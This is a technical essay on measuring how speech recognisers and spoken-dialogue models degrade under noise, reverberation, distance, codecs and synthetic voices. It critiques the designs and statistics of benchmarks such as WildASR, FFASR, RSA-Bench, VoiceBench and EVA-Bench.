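If a call centre weights a recogniser's error rates by how often each condition occurs, it assumes that each call has only one problem. But a phone call from someone walking around a tiled kitchen combines a codec, reverberation and a changing microphone distance. None of WildASR's settings combines a codec with a room, so its error rates don't measure how well a recogniser handles such a call. WildASR also uses simulated rooms rather than real ones.

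### How two factors interact

Two factors interact if their joint damage differs from the sum of their separate damage. Let E₀ be the error rate on the clean clips, E_A and E_B the rates with one factor each, and E_AB the rate with both. Then

Interaction = E_AB − E_A − E_B + E₀

Suppose a recogniser has an error rate of 4% on clean speech, 10% with noise and 9% with reverberation. Noise adds 6 points and reverberation adds 5, so if the effects were additive, the error rate would be 15% on clips with both. If the measured rate is 25%, the interaction is 10 points.

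A positive interaction is plausible because a recogniser often infers a blurred sound from the surrounding words, and noise can hide those words.

The interaction can also be negative. If noise makes 40% of the words unrecognisable and reverberation independently makes 50% unrecognisable, the two together make 70% unrecognisable, not 90%, because 20% of the words are affected by both and count only once. The interaction is −20 points, although neither factor protects against the other.

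The size of an interaction depends on whether it is measured in absolute or relative terms. In the example with a clean error rate of 4%, noise multiplies the errors by 2.5 and reverberation by 2.25. Applying both multiples gives 22.5%, close to the measured 25%, so there is hardly any interaction in relative terms. A tester who claims an interaction should therefore publish the error rates for clean speech, noise alone, reverberation alone, and both together.

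### One factor at a time or every combination

WildASR varies one factor at a time, so each condition is meant to differ from clean speech in one respect. A factorial design tests every combination of the settings. If noise and reverberation can each be on or off, the four resulting conditions give two estimates of the effect of reverberation, one in quiet and one in noise. The difference between these estimates is the interaction. The statistician Ronald Fisher argued for factorial designs in the 1920s while planning crop trials, partly because every plot then provides information about every treatment.

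The drawback is the number of conditions, which grows much faster than the number of factors:

| Factors | One at a time | All single factors and pairs | Every on-off combination | Every combination of three levels and off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| 3 | 4 | 7 | 8 | 64 |
| 5 | 6 | 16 | 32 | 1,024 |
| 8 | 9 | 37 | 256 | 65,536 |

The first three columns of counts assume one severity level for each factor. WildASR has thirteen degraded settings and a clean one. Crossing them all would give 300 conditions, from ten room options (none, or three reverberation times at three distances), three codec options, five noise-gap options and two clipping options. With 947 English utterances of about ten seconds each, every recogniser would have to transcribe 284,100 clips, or nearly 800 hours of audio, for English alone.

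Testers can avoid most of this work by testing factors in pairs, which are usually the combinations of most interest. Five factors have only ten pairs. Alternatively, a carefully chosen half of the 32 on-off combinations is enough to estimate all five separate effects and all ten pairwise interactions, provided there are no interactions among three or more factors. The intended use can narrow the choice further. The maker of a kitchen speaker needs to cross distance with noise, and a call centre needs to cross the codec with pauses.

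The order in which degradations are applied also matters. In a phone call, the room changes the voice before noise mixes with it at the microphone. If the microphone overloads, it clips the mixture, and the codec then compresses the clipped signal. A tester who applies the codec before the clipping gets different audio, even if the test condition has the same label.

WildASR contains one very large interaction between an acoustic factor and the kind of speech. Noise gaps raised the error rate by 65 more points on English conversation than on reading.

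### Moving talkers at three noise levels

FFASR has a small factorial design of its own, because it tests still and moving talkers in each of its three noise bands. For a moving talker, Saini and colleagues let the room impulse response change with time:

y[t] = h[t,0]·s[t] + h[t,1]·s[t−1] + … + n[t]

The program interpolates between impulse responses along a path through the room, updating about 15.6 times a second. The talker covers the whole path during six seconds of speech, while the noise sources stay in place. The paper gives no walking speeds, and motion has only one severity level.

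The table shows the average word error rates of the fifteen leading systems. The last two columns give the penalty in relative terms, and the final one approximates the share of words recognised as 100% minus the error rate.

| Noise band | Still talker | Moving talker | Penalty in points | Range across systems | Penalty as a share of the still error rate | Penalty as a share of the words recognised |
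|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High SNR | 10.1% | 11.5% | 1.3 | 0.1 to 1.9 | 13% | 1.4% |
| Middle SNR | 20.5% | 23.2% | 2.7 | 1.2 to 4.7 | 13% | 3.4% |
| Low SNR | 41.3% | 43.5% | 2.2 | 0.1 to 3.8 | 5% | 3.7% |

The penalty was largest in the middle band, although Saini and colleagues had expected it to grow steadily with the noise. They suggest that noise already causes most of the errors in the low band and hides the effect of motion. They argue that little accuracy is left to lose in the high band, which is hard to reconcile with systems that get about 90% of the words right there. They present both explanations as interpretations, not measurements.

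Measured in percentage points, the penalty depends on the noise level, but the pattern changes with the scale. The penalty is the same share of the errors on stationary talkers in the high and middle bands, and a smaller share in the low band. As a share of the words systems still recognise, it grows with the noise, as Saini and colleagues had expected.

The still and moving clips are not strict pairs, which also limits what these numbers can show. Motion changes the talker's distance and therefore the SNR, so a scene from the middle band can land in another band once the talker moves. Saini and colleagues consider this effect minor because the two sets of clips have closely matching SNR distributions, but they give no figures for the match. The average error rate falls by about 2.6 points per decibel between the centres of the low and middle bands (2 and 10 dB). If the moving clips in the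 middle band had an average SNR one decibel lower than the still clips, that alone would produce about the observed penalty. Nearly every system shows a penalty, but an SNR mismatch could still explain this because all systems transcribe the same clips.

Saini and colleagues plan to add a paired version. A tester could also render each scene twice, once with the talker moving and once with the talker standing still at a point on the path, and adjust the noise so both clips have the same SNR.

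### Noise and reverberation together in SUPERB

An older study, *A Large-Scale Evaluation of Speech Foundation Models* (Yang, Chang and colleagues, 2024), tested noise and reverberation separately and then combined. It describes SUPERB, a benchmark for models that learn general features of speech, mostly from unlabelled recordings. For each task, SUPERB freezes the model and trains a small predictor on its output. The robustness test covers phoneme recognition, speaker identification and emotion recognition, so it does not measure word errors.

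They added recorded noise at an SNR of 3, 6 or 9 dB, applied reverberation, or did both. The training clips used simulated impulse responses and the test clips used real ones. In the combined condition, they added the noise first and then the reverberation, which gives

y = h ∗ (s + n)

The noise therefore passes through the same impulse response as the speech, as if it came from the talker's mouth. In FFASR, each noise source has its own position in the room and its own impulse response.

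On clean speech, Data2vec Large had the lowest phoneme error rate of the four models (2.55%), compared with 3.22% for WavLM Large. WavLM was more robust to the distortions and overtook Data2vec when Yang and colleagues applied both. The models' ranking on speaker identification and emotion recognition did not change.

This reversal could happen without an interaction between noise and reverberation. Suppose noise degrades Data2vec by 0.4 points more than WavLM, and reverberation does the same. If the effects add up, Data2vec would keep a lead of about 0.3 points under either factor alone and trail by about 0.1 points under both. A buyer could predict such a reversal by adding the degradations measured one at a time. That prediction would fail only if the factors interacted, and Yang and colleagues show these results in a chart without the numbers needed to check for an interaction.

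Their predictors were also trained on distorted speech. The test therefore shows how much phonetic information a model preserves for a predictor trained on similar distortion, which is an easier situation than using a recogniser in an unfamiliar room.

### Scenes made of several natural sounds

*RSA-Bench* makes the strongest case for testing with layered natural sound. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *RSA-Bench*, argue that most robustness tests use artificial noise or a single interfering sound, while real places have several sounds that come and go. They built four scenes from recorded clips:

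- Pasture has cows, dogs, hens and sheep.
- Extreme weather has rain, wind, thunder and wind chimes.
- The classroom has a ticking clock, coughing, typing and drinking.
- Outdoors has children playing, birds, a stream and footsteps on grass.

For each speech clip, the program draws one to four sounds from a scene, repeats or cuts them to match the length of the speech, and adds them to it. It then limits the result to the largest amplitude the format allows. Combining four scenes with four sound counts gives sixteen noisy conditions. Zhang and colleagues tested eleven audio language models on six tasks, using both the clean clips and the noisy ones. The transcription task uses audiobook sentences from LibriSpeech.

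The next table shows word error rates for three of the models in the outdoor scene.

| Sounds added | SNR if each sound has the energy of the speech | Qwen2-Audio | Step-Audio 2 mini | Qwen3-Omni |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no noise | 3.5% | 3.9% | 1.7% |
| 1 | 0 dB | 8.5% | 7.6% | 5.7% |
| 2 | −3 dB | 19.7% | 20.5% | 48.4% |
| 3 | −4.8 dB | 36.0% | 34.5% | 259.6% |
| 4 | −6 dB | 54.8% | 66.7% | 557.2% |

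Qwen3-Omni had the lowest error rate of all eleven models with one interfering sound but the highest with four. Zhang and colleagues report that in the hardest conditions, models stopped transcribing and produced conversational replies or gibberish. Testing with only one interfering sound would not have revealed the change in ranking or these failures.

Error rates also differed greatly between scenes. With three sounds, the median error rate of the eleven models was 18.4% in the classroom, 36.6% in the pasture, 46.5% in extreme weather and 61.6% outdoors. Qwen3-Omni had the lowest rate in the classroom, at 4.8%.

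These results show that some failures appear only in difficult mixtures, but the design cannot show why, because adding sounds also makes the noise louder. If each sound has the same energy as the speech, four sounds together have four times the energy of the speech, and that extra loudness alone could explain the rise in errors. It is also unclear how loud each sound was. The paper describes matching the energies but then sets the scaling factor to 1, which could mean that the sounds kept their original loudness. In both cases, louder mixtures are more likely to reach the amplitude limit, so clipping may also contribute to the errors.

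Zhang and colleagues attribute the outdoor failures to sounds that resemble voices, such as children's laughter. But the outdoor scene also contains a stream, which can cover speech continuously, and they do not report error rates for individual sounds. They explain the good classroom results by the gaps that typing and ticking leave, in which speech remains clear. Such gaps could account for much of the difference between the scenes, even if voice-like sounds have no special effect.

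The classroom scene also lacks a classroom's acoustics, because the program adds the sounds directly to dry speech, with no room response for the talker or the noise. The seventeen conditions also do not include steady artificial noise at a matching SNR, so they cannot show that natural scenes reveal failures that simpler noise would miss.

A factorial version could use the same materials. The four outdoor sounds have sixteen combinations, including one with no sounds. A tester could run each combination at the same total SNR to see whether the children, the stream or a particular pair causes the collapse.

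Zhang and colleagues also claim that noise harms reasoning more than recognition. Step-Audio 2 mini, for example, answered 75% of spoken arithmetic questions correctly on clean audio and 47% with one outdoor sound, while its word error rate rose only from 3.9% to 7.6%. Small recognition errors could account for this drop. If a question has twelve essential words, and the model mishears each one independently at those rates, the share of questions with all twelve intact falls from 62% to 39%. That would lower accuracy from 75% to about 47% with no loss of reasoning ability. The calculation is only illustrative, because the error rates come from audiobooks, not the arithmetic questions.

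### When noise removal adds another factor

Many devices run a noise-removal program before recognition, and it can do damage of its own. Zhang and colleagues tried four such programs on classroom clips and gave the results to Qwen2-Audio. Every program made transcription worse:

| Treatment | One sound | Four sounds |
|---|---|---|
| No noise removal | 4.2% | 14.6% |
| Wavelet method | 5.6% | 30.6% |
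| DeepFilterNet | 7.7% | 32.6% |
| RNNoise | 7.7% | 36.5% |
| noisereduce | 12.9% | 55.7% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the model tolerates natural noise better than the distortions that noise removal introduces. They think this is probably because such models are trained on many background sounds. But their table has only one result for clean speech, 3.45%, measured without noise removal. The results don't show whether the noise removal programs damage all speech or only speech mixed with noise, which a developer needs to know before leaving noise removal on all the time.

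### A real office and its simulation

FFASR's fourteen furnished rooms are all simulated. To check them, Saini and colleagues used 44 RIRs measured in one office and simulated a counterpart to each. The measurements cover six microphone positions and three acoustic treatments. The reverberation time was about 0.9 seconds with bare brick walls, 0.6 with furniture and 0.3 with absorbing panels. The researchers made 2,000 test clips from the measured RIRs and 2,000 from the simulated ones.

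The fifteen leading systems averaged 29.0% on the measured version and 27.7% on the simulated one. The absolute difference averaged 1.7 points per system. The real responses were slightly harder on average. Saini and colleagues describe the differences as small and roughly centred on zero, but their 95% interval for the average difference runs from 0.7 to 1.9 points.

For the fifteen systems, the difference ranged from −2.5 to 2.8 points. Saini and colleagues also report gaps of up to 12.7 points for fragile systems, which must be among the other nine on the leaderboard. Small differences between two versions of a room apparently cause these systems to make many errors. The simulation is least reliable for developers of fragile systems, who are the most likely to need a far-field test.

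The results also show that the simulation can't rank good systems finely. The differences between simulated and real error rates have a standard deviation of 1.2 points, so two systems with the same error rate in the simulated office could easily be 3 points apart in the real one. A gap of that size hardly matters when systems differ by 20 points, but it could change the order of two neighbours in a ranking.

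Shared noise may also make the agreement look better than it is. Error rates near 28% are almost three times the average in FFASR's high band, which suggests that the office clips contain a lot of noise, although the paper does not describe any. The same noise would cause errors in both versions and hide some of the effect of simulating the room.

The measured version combines speech from an anechoic chamber with measured responses, so even that version is not a recording of people talking in an office. Neither version includes the way people in a real office turn their heads and raise their voices over noise.

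Saini and colleagues acknowledge that their results apply to one site and say the clearest next step is to measure more rooms. Since Treble sells the simulator, those measurements would be more convincing if another laboratory made them.

### Other checks on simulated rooms

In a broader comparison, also from Treble, Götz, Nielsen and colleagues (2025) measured 72 RIRs in two rooms and reproduced them with three simulators (*Room-acoustic simulations as an alternative to measurements for audio-algorithm evaluation*). They then ran three programs, none of them a speech recogniser, and checked whether each program's scores on simulated audio followed its scores on measured audio. Two of the programs remove reverberation and one estimates the talker's distance.

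| Simulator | Correlation with results on measured audio | Typical error in the quality score of the neural dereverberation program |
|---|---|---|
| Treble, wave-based | 0.73 to 0.92 | 0.22 |
| Treble, ray-based | 0.57 to 0.77 | 0.51 |
| PyRoomAcoustics, ray tracing | 0.10 to 0.56 | 0.81 |

The correlations cover seven measures, and the quality score, PESQ, runs from 1 to 5. The wave-based simulator is clearly the best match, but the comparison is not entirely even because the simulators received different inputs. Treble's simulators used detailed acoustic properties of the walls and a close model of the loudspeaker, while PyRoomAcoustics, a free package, used simpler absorption values and a generic loudspeaker pattern. Treble's ray-based simulator also did better than PyRoomAcoustics, so some of the gap between the best and the worst may come from the inputs rather than from modeling sound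 as waves.

The good result also does not carry over directly to FFASR, which solves the wave equation only up to 2,000 Hz, whereas Götz and colleagues solved it up to 7,000 Hz. Saini and colleagues point out that most consonant energy lies above 2,000 Hz, where FFASR uses geometric simulation, the type that matched measurements less well.

WildASR also simulates its rooms with PyRoomAcoustics, but uses the image-source method instead of ray tracing. Tay and colleagues report no comparison with measured rooms. A threshold in seconds or metres found in simulated rooms may not hold in a real hall, although a generic hall does not need to match any particular building and errors at single positions may average out over many rooms.

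Independent work exists, but it addresses human perception. *On the relevance of acoustic measurements for creating realistic virtual acoustic environments* (Ewert, 2023), from the University of Oldenburg, compares simulations with dummy-head recordings made in a real space and examines how the modelling of the source's directivity affects the match. According to Ewert, geometric simulations can sound highly plausible to people. That is weak evidence about recognisers, which can fail on differences that people don't notice.

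### Real and synthetic voices

Simulating the voice as well as the room can distort a test much more. Tay and colleagues used a text-to-speech program, Qwen3-TTS, to generate synthetic children's speech from the transcripts of English recordings of children. Whisper large-v3 had an error rate of 3.7% on the synthetic speech and 21.7% on the real recordings. It even did slightly better on the synthetic speech than on adults reading other sentences aloud, where its error rate was 4.2%.

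Tay and colleagues listened to the clips and found roughly the right pitch but not the irregularities of real speech, which is why they keep synthetic voices out of WildASR. They conclude that tests with synthetic speech can underestimate how often systems fail. The result supports this, although they report it only for Whisper and one type of speaker.

The 18-point gap probably has several causes, since real recordings also contain background sound and a child's mistakes, which the transcript may not capture exactly. To separate the effect of the voice from that of the recording, a tester could add background sound from the real clips to the synthetic ones, or record adults imitating the children's timing word for word.

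WildASR and FFASR avoid this problem by using real voices for their room tests. Simulating the room in Treble's office changed the leading systems' error rates by less than 3 points, compared with 18 points for simulating the voice. The two figures come from different systems and kinds of speech, but they suggest that testers should be more cautious about synthetic voices than about carefully simulated rooms.

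### What people still understand

A human baseline helps to tell whether a recogniser's error on a degraded clip comes from the recogniser or from the clip. In the human check of WildASR, independent annotators reviewed samples in random order without knowing each sample's source. Tay and colleagues take the average error rate of 4.7% as evidence that the speech is still intelligible and that the failures come from the models.

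That is convincing for the worst conversational results, because people who make errors on about 5% of words overall cannot have lost most of the words in every condition where the systems fail. But the paper does not report the number of samples or annotators, the results for each condition, or whether people could replay a clip. People could have had a 60% error rate in the harshest rooms and still averaged 4.7% overall, if a twentieth of the samples came from those rooms and the error rate on the rest was about 1.8%.

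Human results for each condition would let a tester separate the degradation that people also experience from the part specific to the recogniser. If reverberation raises the human error rate by 8 points and a recogniser's by 20, a better recogniser could recover at least 12 of those 20 points. The human result is a reasonable target but not a strict limit, because a machine could in principle use details that people miss.

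This matters more when several factors are combined, because each added factor can push the audio closer to the point where nobody understands it. RSA-Bench's mixtures with four sounds may be near that point. Even there, inaudible speech alone cannot explain an error rate of 557%, which requires a great deal of inserted text.

### From synthetic tests to natural recordings

A single-factor test is most useful if systems that do well on artificial reverberation also do well in real echoing rooms. The evidence that this holds for speech models is indirect. Likhomanenko, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Rethinking Evaluation in ASR*, found that average word error rate over a large enough set of benchmarks was a good proxy for performance on real, noisy recordings. They also found that adding reverberation and noise to the training data generally helped models on other data sets.

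The training result suggests that artificial degradations share something with natural ones, but it does not show that a system's error rate at a reverberation time of 0.8 seconds predicts its error rate in a real room. The proxy was also an average over many benchmarks rather than a test that isolates one factor, and the models are several generations old.

Image recognition has a more direct test. *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues, 2025) studied models that label every pixel of a street photograph as road, car, pedestrian and so on, all trained on the same clear images. It compared their accuracy on images with fifteen types of artificial damage, at medium severity, with their accuracy on photographs taken at night and in rain, snow and fog.

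| Artificial damage | Real condition | Correlation across models |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all fifteen types | All real conditions | 0.759 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

The average result across the fifteen types of artificial damage predicted real performance fairly well, and the worst result predicted it slightly better. Individual types were much less consistent predictors. Artificial frost even predicted results in real fog better than artificial fog did. A test labelled "fog" may therefore be a poor measure of performance in fog, and the same could be true of a low-pass filter labelled "far-field".

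Even the high correlations may partly reflect general model quality, because a model that does better on clear images will tend to do better on images with artificial or natural damage. Agnihotri and colleagues compare the scores without subtracting the clear-weather result. To test whether artificial snow predicts the loss from real snow, they would need to correlate the drops in accuracy.

The AMI meetings have parallel headset and distant recordings, so they could provide such a test for speech. A tester could convolve the headset recordings with simulated responses for a similar meeting room, then measure how much each recogniser degrades on the simulated and the real distant audio. With twenty or more recognisers, the tester could see whether those that degrade most in simulation also degrade most in the real room. Repeating this with noise alone, reverberation alone and both would show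 which best predicts the real degradation.

The age of the AMI recordings is a weakness. Lebryk and colleagues warn that a sufficiently capable model could learn the transcription conventions of several benchmarks and switch between them based on incidental features of the sound. Such a recogniser might follow AMI's conventions on the real distant audio but not on the simulated copies, and the gap between the two would then reflect transcription conventions rather than acoustics. Recording new meetings with the same microphone arrangement and keeping them private would avoid this.

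## Testing spoken-dialogue models one factor at a time

Transcription conventions matter much less when a model answers the talker instead of transcribing the speech. But an answer has no reference transcript to score it against. Two good replies to "how do I get red wine out of a shirt?" may not share a sentence, so word error rate can't measure their quality. A bad reply also has more possible causes than a bad transcript. The model may mishear the question, hear it correctly and reason badly, or work out the right answer and say it unintelligibly.

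The paired design still works for spoken-dialogue models. The tester plays the model a clean and a degraded recording of the same question, scores both answers by the same standard, and takes the difference between the two scores.

### Scoring an answer

Most benchmarks give a language model the question and the answer and ask it for a grade, usually from 1 to 5. The judge has to be given what the talker really said, because if it had only the tested model's version of the question, a fluent answer to a misheard question would get full marks. *VoiceBench*, by Chen, Yue and colleagues, uses GPT-4o mini to grade answers to open questions and multiplies the grades by 20, so the worst possible answer scores 20, not 0.

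For questions with short factual answers in TELEVAL, Li and colleagues list the acceptable answers and count a reply as correct if it contains any of them. This avoids the randomness of a judge, but a reply that names three rivers gets credit even if only one is right.

*EVA-Bench* (Bogavelli, Gauthier Melançon and colleagues, 2026) measures whether a voice agent completes the customer's task. A simulated customer phones the agent, for example to rebook a flight, and a program then checks whether the company's database is in exactly the right state. The call fails if even one change is missing or extra.

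Judge models agree with people about as well as people agree with each other. Bogavelli and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.78 to 0.85 between their judges and human raters, and 0.74 to 0.83 between two human raters. A judge that is slightly too lenient does little harm in a paired test, because it is lenient on both recordings.

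Some scores can improve as the audio gets worse. Chen and colleagues measure safety by how often a model answers harmful requests with a stock phrase such as "Sorry, I cannot". A model that apologises because it can't make out a noisy request would count as safe.

### Hearing, reasoning and speaking

A text-input control helps to separate mishearing from bad reasoning. The tester types the exact question to the model, then plays the clean recording and the degraded one. With the three scores on a 100-point scale called T, C and D, the differences are:

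| Difference | What it measures |
|---|---|
| 100 − T | Points lost even when the model reads the exact question |
| T − C | Cost of listening to clean speech instead of reading |
| C − D | Cost of the acoustic factor |

If T is 80, C is 72 and D is 60, perfect hearing could raise the score from 60 to about 80, and the remaining 20 points depend on knowledge and reasoning.

VoiceBench, which Chen and colleagues first posted in 2024, tests assistants from that period, each with both text and speech. On spoken questions, two pipelines, each a Whisper recogniser followed by a language model, beat every open end-to-end model by more than 20 points. LLaMA-Omni, one of the end-to-end models, uses the same Whisper encoder and the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model as one of the pipelines, so the choice of components can't explain its lower score. A low text score for LLaMA-Omni would suggest that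 retraining it for speech had damaged the language model, while a high one would point to the connection between the encoder and the language model.

Typed questions are an imperfect control, since a model trained on spoken questions may answer typed ones in a different style. They also can't show whether bad audio harms reasoning beyond the words misheard, as Zhang and colleagues claimed it does on RSA-Bench's arithmetic questions. To check, a tester could ask the model to repeat the degraded question, then type in the misheard version. If the model gives the same wrong answer, mishearing is enough to explain the failure.

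A model's spoken answers can score far below its written ones. In the 2025 VocalBench tests, Liu and colleagues graded Kimi-Audio's answers to maths questions at 4.72 when written and 1.52 when spoken. The scores differ because the model writes complex formulas that its speech output can't express. Subtracting the clean score removes much of this effect, but it still matters whether text or speech is graded. MiMo-Audio's score under harsh acoustics in TELEVAL (57%) is the best of any model, but it measures only the text output. When Li and colleagues transcribed the model's speech and compared it with its text, the two agreed by only 32%, though transcription errors may explain part of the mismatch.

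In *VCB Bench*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025) transcribe the spoken reply and have GPT-4o grade the transcript. This is closer to what a user hears, but a transcription error can lower the model's score.

### Severity levels in VocalBench and TELEVAL

VoiceBench varies the talker (age, accent and pitch), the recording (including reverberation, noise and clipping) and the wording (grammatical errors, mispronunciations and hesitations). Chen and colleagues found that unfamiliar accents, recording conditions and mispronunciations hurt performance most. They concluded that models with weaker speech encoders were much more vulnerable.

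Liu and colleagues made their own degraded recordings for VocalBench from 100 chat questions in synthetic voices, because VoiceBench's were not public at the time. Based on the clip counts, there appear to be six levels each of white noise, background noise and reverberation, eight of the low-pass filter that simulates distance, and five each of packet loss and clipping. They used Qwen2.5-max to judge the answers of twelve models, none with more than about nine billion parameters.

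Liu and colleagues measure the damage with a preserve rate, the degraded score divided by the clean one. This makes weak models look more robust than they are, because the lowest possible grade seems to be 1, which was Mini-Omni's average for its written maths answers. If so, a model with a clean score of 1.65 can't have a preserve rate below 61%. The last column of the next table corrects for this by subtracting 1 from both scores before dividing. The results are for a reverberation time of 3 seconds, and the clean scores are calculated from the published rates.

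| Model | Clean | Reverberant | Preserve rate | Corrected rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-Audio | 3.09 | 2.96 | 96% | 94% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 3.52 | 2.98 | 85% | 79% |
| Mini-Omni | 1.65 | 1.34 | 81% | 52% |
| MiniCPM-o 2.6 | 3.13 | 2.50 | 80% | 70% |
| Baichuan-Omni-1.5 | 3.83 | 2.38 | 62% | 49% |
| GLM-4-Voice | 3.66 | 1.67 | 46% | 25% |

By the published rate, Mini-Omni copes with reverberation slightly better than MiniCPM-o. After the correction, it is 18 points behind.

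Models are also sensitive to different factors. Kimi-Audio has a higher preserve rate than Qwen2.5-Omni under reverberation, but a lower one when the filter removes everything above 400 Hz (87% against 95%). Differences of a few points may be chance, since VocalNet-8B scored 102% under heavy clipping, which is unlikely to have helped it.

TELEVAL tests eleven acoustic conditions in Chinese, and its main robustness score averages the results under the worst ones. In its current version, which covers models from 2024 and 2025, GPT-4o-Audio ranks first on basic knowledge with 52.9% but seventh of twelve on robustness with 38.8%. The two tests use different questions, so the 14-point gap doesn't measure how much bad audio lowers the model's score. The robustness score is also absolute, so it depends on both a model's knowledge and its ability to handle bad audio. Li and colleagues plot each model's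 drop from clean speech separately, and those drops are a better measure of the effect of the acoustics.

### Re-recorded questions in VCB Bench

Hu and colleagues use no synthetic speech. For most conditions, the original speaker recorded the question again wherever possible, for example in a noisy place. This keeps the voice the same and, unlike processing the original recording, captures how people naturally speak in noise. But the second reading is never identical to the first, and Hu and colleagues report no reverberation times, distances or noise levels. They made the fast, loud and quiet versions by processing the originals.

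The table shows the change in score from the matching clean questions, in points on a scale from 20 to 100. VCB Bench first appeared in October 2025, and its results now include models from the end of that year.

| Model | Echo | Far field | Fast speech | Quieter speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4-Voice | −35 | −7 | −49 | −2 |
| Kimi-Audio | −22 | −3 | −4 | −4 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | −18 | +3 | 0 | −2 |
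| Baichuan-Audio | −25 | −6 | −17 | −3 |
| Step-Audio 2 mini | −38 | −6 | −14 | +1 |
| MiMo-Audio | −28 | −2 | −41 | −4 |
| GPT-4o-Audio | −24 | −28 | −47 | −1 |
| Qwen3-Omni | −27 | +3 | −3 | −2 |
| Fun-Audio-Chat | −37 | −5 | −9 | 0 |

In VCB Bench, echo lowered every model's score, by 28 points on average. Far-field speech lowered scores by an average of 6 points, or 3 with GPT-4o-Audio excluded. GPT-4o-Audio lost 28 points on far-field speech, but the steps between scores imply that the test had only 35 questions, so this result needs repeating on a larger set. Quieter speech made almost no difference. This is somewhat reassuring for simulated distance tests, in which distant clips may also be quieter, although VCB Bench doesn't report how much it lowered the volume.

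Hu and colleagues write that GLM-4-Voice's score fell from over 80 to below 40 under echo, fast speech and elderly speech. Their detailed results show this only for fast speech, where it fell from 88 to 39. It fell from 79 to 44 under echo and from 80 to 46 on elderly speech. These lower scores are still very poor, equivalent to an average grade of about 2 out of 5.

### Phone calls with a simulated customer

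In a conversation, an agent that mishears can recover by asking again, or make things worse by acting on the mistake. EVA-Bench captures both, but its clean and noisy calls are less closely matched. Each pair of calls starts from the same goal, but the customer's later words depend on what the agent says, so the two calls soon diverge. The simulated customer can also depart from its instructions. In automatic checks on four of the systems, 12% of calls needed to be run again, almost always for this reason.

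The benchmark can change the customer's accent, background noise, connection quality, personality and speaking style, separately or together. Bogavelli and colleagues criticise an earlier benchmark, τ-Voice, for changing accent and personality together. Their reported runs cover a French accent, coffee-shop noise and both at once, each at one severity level. Of the twelve systems they tested, seven are pipelines. Three are speech-to-speech models, which take in and produce audio directly, and two are hybrids, which take in audio directly but use a separate program to speak.

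On clean audio, the pipelines completed an average of 51% of the tasks and the speech-to-speech systems 52%. The two groups then diverged:

| Condition | Pipelines, change in tasks completed | Speech-to-speech systems |
|---|---|---|
| French accent | −10 points | No significant loss |
| Coffee-shop noise | −10 points | −4 points |
| Both | −19 points | Loss of no more than 5 points |

The four conditions, including clean audio, form a small factorial design. For the pipelines, the separate losses add up to 20 points and the measured joint loss is 19, so the factors hardly interact on average. Individual systems may still have interactions that cancel out in the average.

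Noise also worsened turn-taking for both groups, meaning that agents were less able to reply promptly without interrupting. Turn-taking was the measure most sensitive to accent and noise. A test that only counts transcription errors would not detect these changes.

In these calls, random variation between attempts at the same task accounted for 53% to 100% of the variance in scores computed by fixed rules. If a system has an even chance of completing each task, a few attempts at each of 90 scenarios per condition give a margin of error of roughly ±8 points on the drop in its completion rate. The test could therefore miss a 5-point drop in a speech-to-speech system.

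### The same answer as on clean audio

Accuracy measures how many answers are right. Answer consistency measures how many stay the same when the audio gets worse:

Consistency = 100 · (questions with the same answer on clean and degraded audio) / (all questions)

*AnchorPrompt* (Mousavi, Ivry and colleagues, 2026) measures consistency on multiple-choice questions about recordings of speech, music and other sounds, counting a refusal as one more possible answer. Calculating consistency doesn't require knowing the right answers, but a model that is always wrong in the same way, or always refuses, scores 100%, so the paper also reports accuracy.

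The two measures differ because changed answers can cancel out. Let a be the percentage of questions that go from right to wrong, b the percentage that go from wrong to right, and c the percentage that go from one wrong answer to another. Then

Loss of accuracy = a − b

100 − Consistency = a + b + c

With a reverberation time of 1 second, Qwen3-Omni lost 4.4 points of accuracy on the MMAU question set, but its consistency was only 83.4%, meaning that about one answer in six changed. Someone using the model in an echoing room would therefore see far more instability than the accuracy loss suggests. Changes from right to wrong exceeded changes from wrong to right by 4.4 points, and all changes together came to 16.6%, so up to 6.1% of the questions may have gone from wrong to right.

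AnchorPrompt is a method for making models more stable. Mousavi and colleagues leave the model unchanged and train eight vectors, which they insert between the audio and the question. They train the vectors so that the model answers noisy or partly masked audio as it answers the clean recording, even if that answer is wrong. The training did not include reverberation, so testing on reverberant audio shows whether the benefit carries over to a distortion the vectors weren't trained on.

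Across three models and three question sets, consistency under reverberation rose in seven of nine cases, while the accuracy loss shrank in five. In two cases, one measure improved while the other worsened. For Qwen2.5-Omni on the SAKURA set, consistency rose from 75.9% to 79.8%, but the accuracy loss grew from 8.5 to 9.0 points. The vectors had also raised clean accuracy from 65.9% to 75.1%, so accuracy under reverberation still rose by almost 9 points, a gain that neither measure shows.

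A model can also look consistent because it barely uses the audio. Audio Flamingo 3, another of the models tested, picked an answer for every question even when the recording was completely silent, so its consistency needs checking with the silent-audio control from *EchoDistill*.

When replies are open-ended, a judge has to decide whether two differently worded replies give the same answer. The tester also has to measure how often the answer changes between two runs on the same clean recording. Mousavi and colleagues avoid this variation by switching off randomness, but live voice agents such as those in EVA-Bench vary from call to call.

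### Pipelines and end-to-end models

In VoiceBench, Chen and colleagues found pipelines more resilient to bad audio than end-to-end models, but in EVA-Bench, Bogavelli and colleagues found that pipelines lost far more accuracy. The age of the systems probably explains much of the disagreement. Most of VoiceBench's end-to-end models were small open ones from around 2024, and the commercial exception, GPT-4o-Audio, was already close to its pipeline counterpart on clean speech. EVA-Bench compares 2026 commercial systems from OpenAI and Google with pipelines built from current components.

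In a pipeline, once the recogniser writes "fifty" for "fifteen", the language model can't go back to the sound. An end-to-end model still has the encoded audio when a later sentence makes "fifteen" more likely. In EVA-Bench, pipelines that got more names, dates and confirmation codes right also completed more tasks, with a correlation of 0.93 across the seven systems. A one-character mistake in a confirmation code hardly changes the word error rate, but it can make the call fail.

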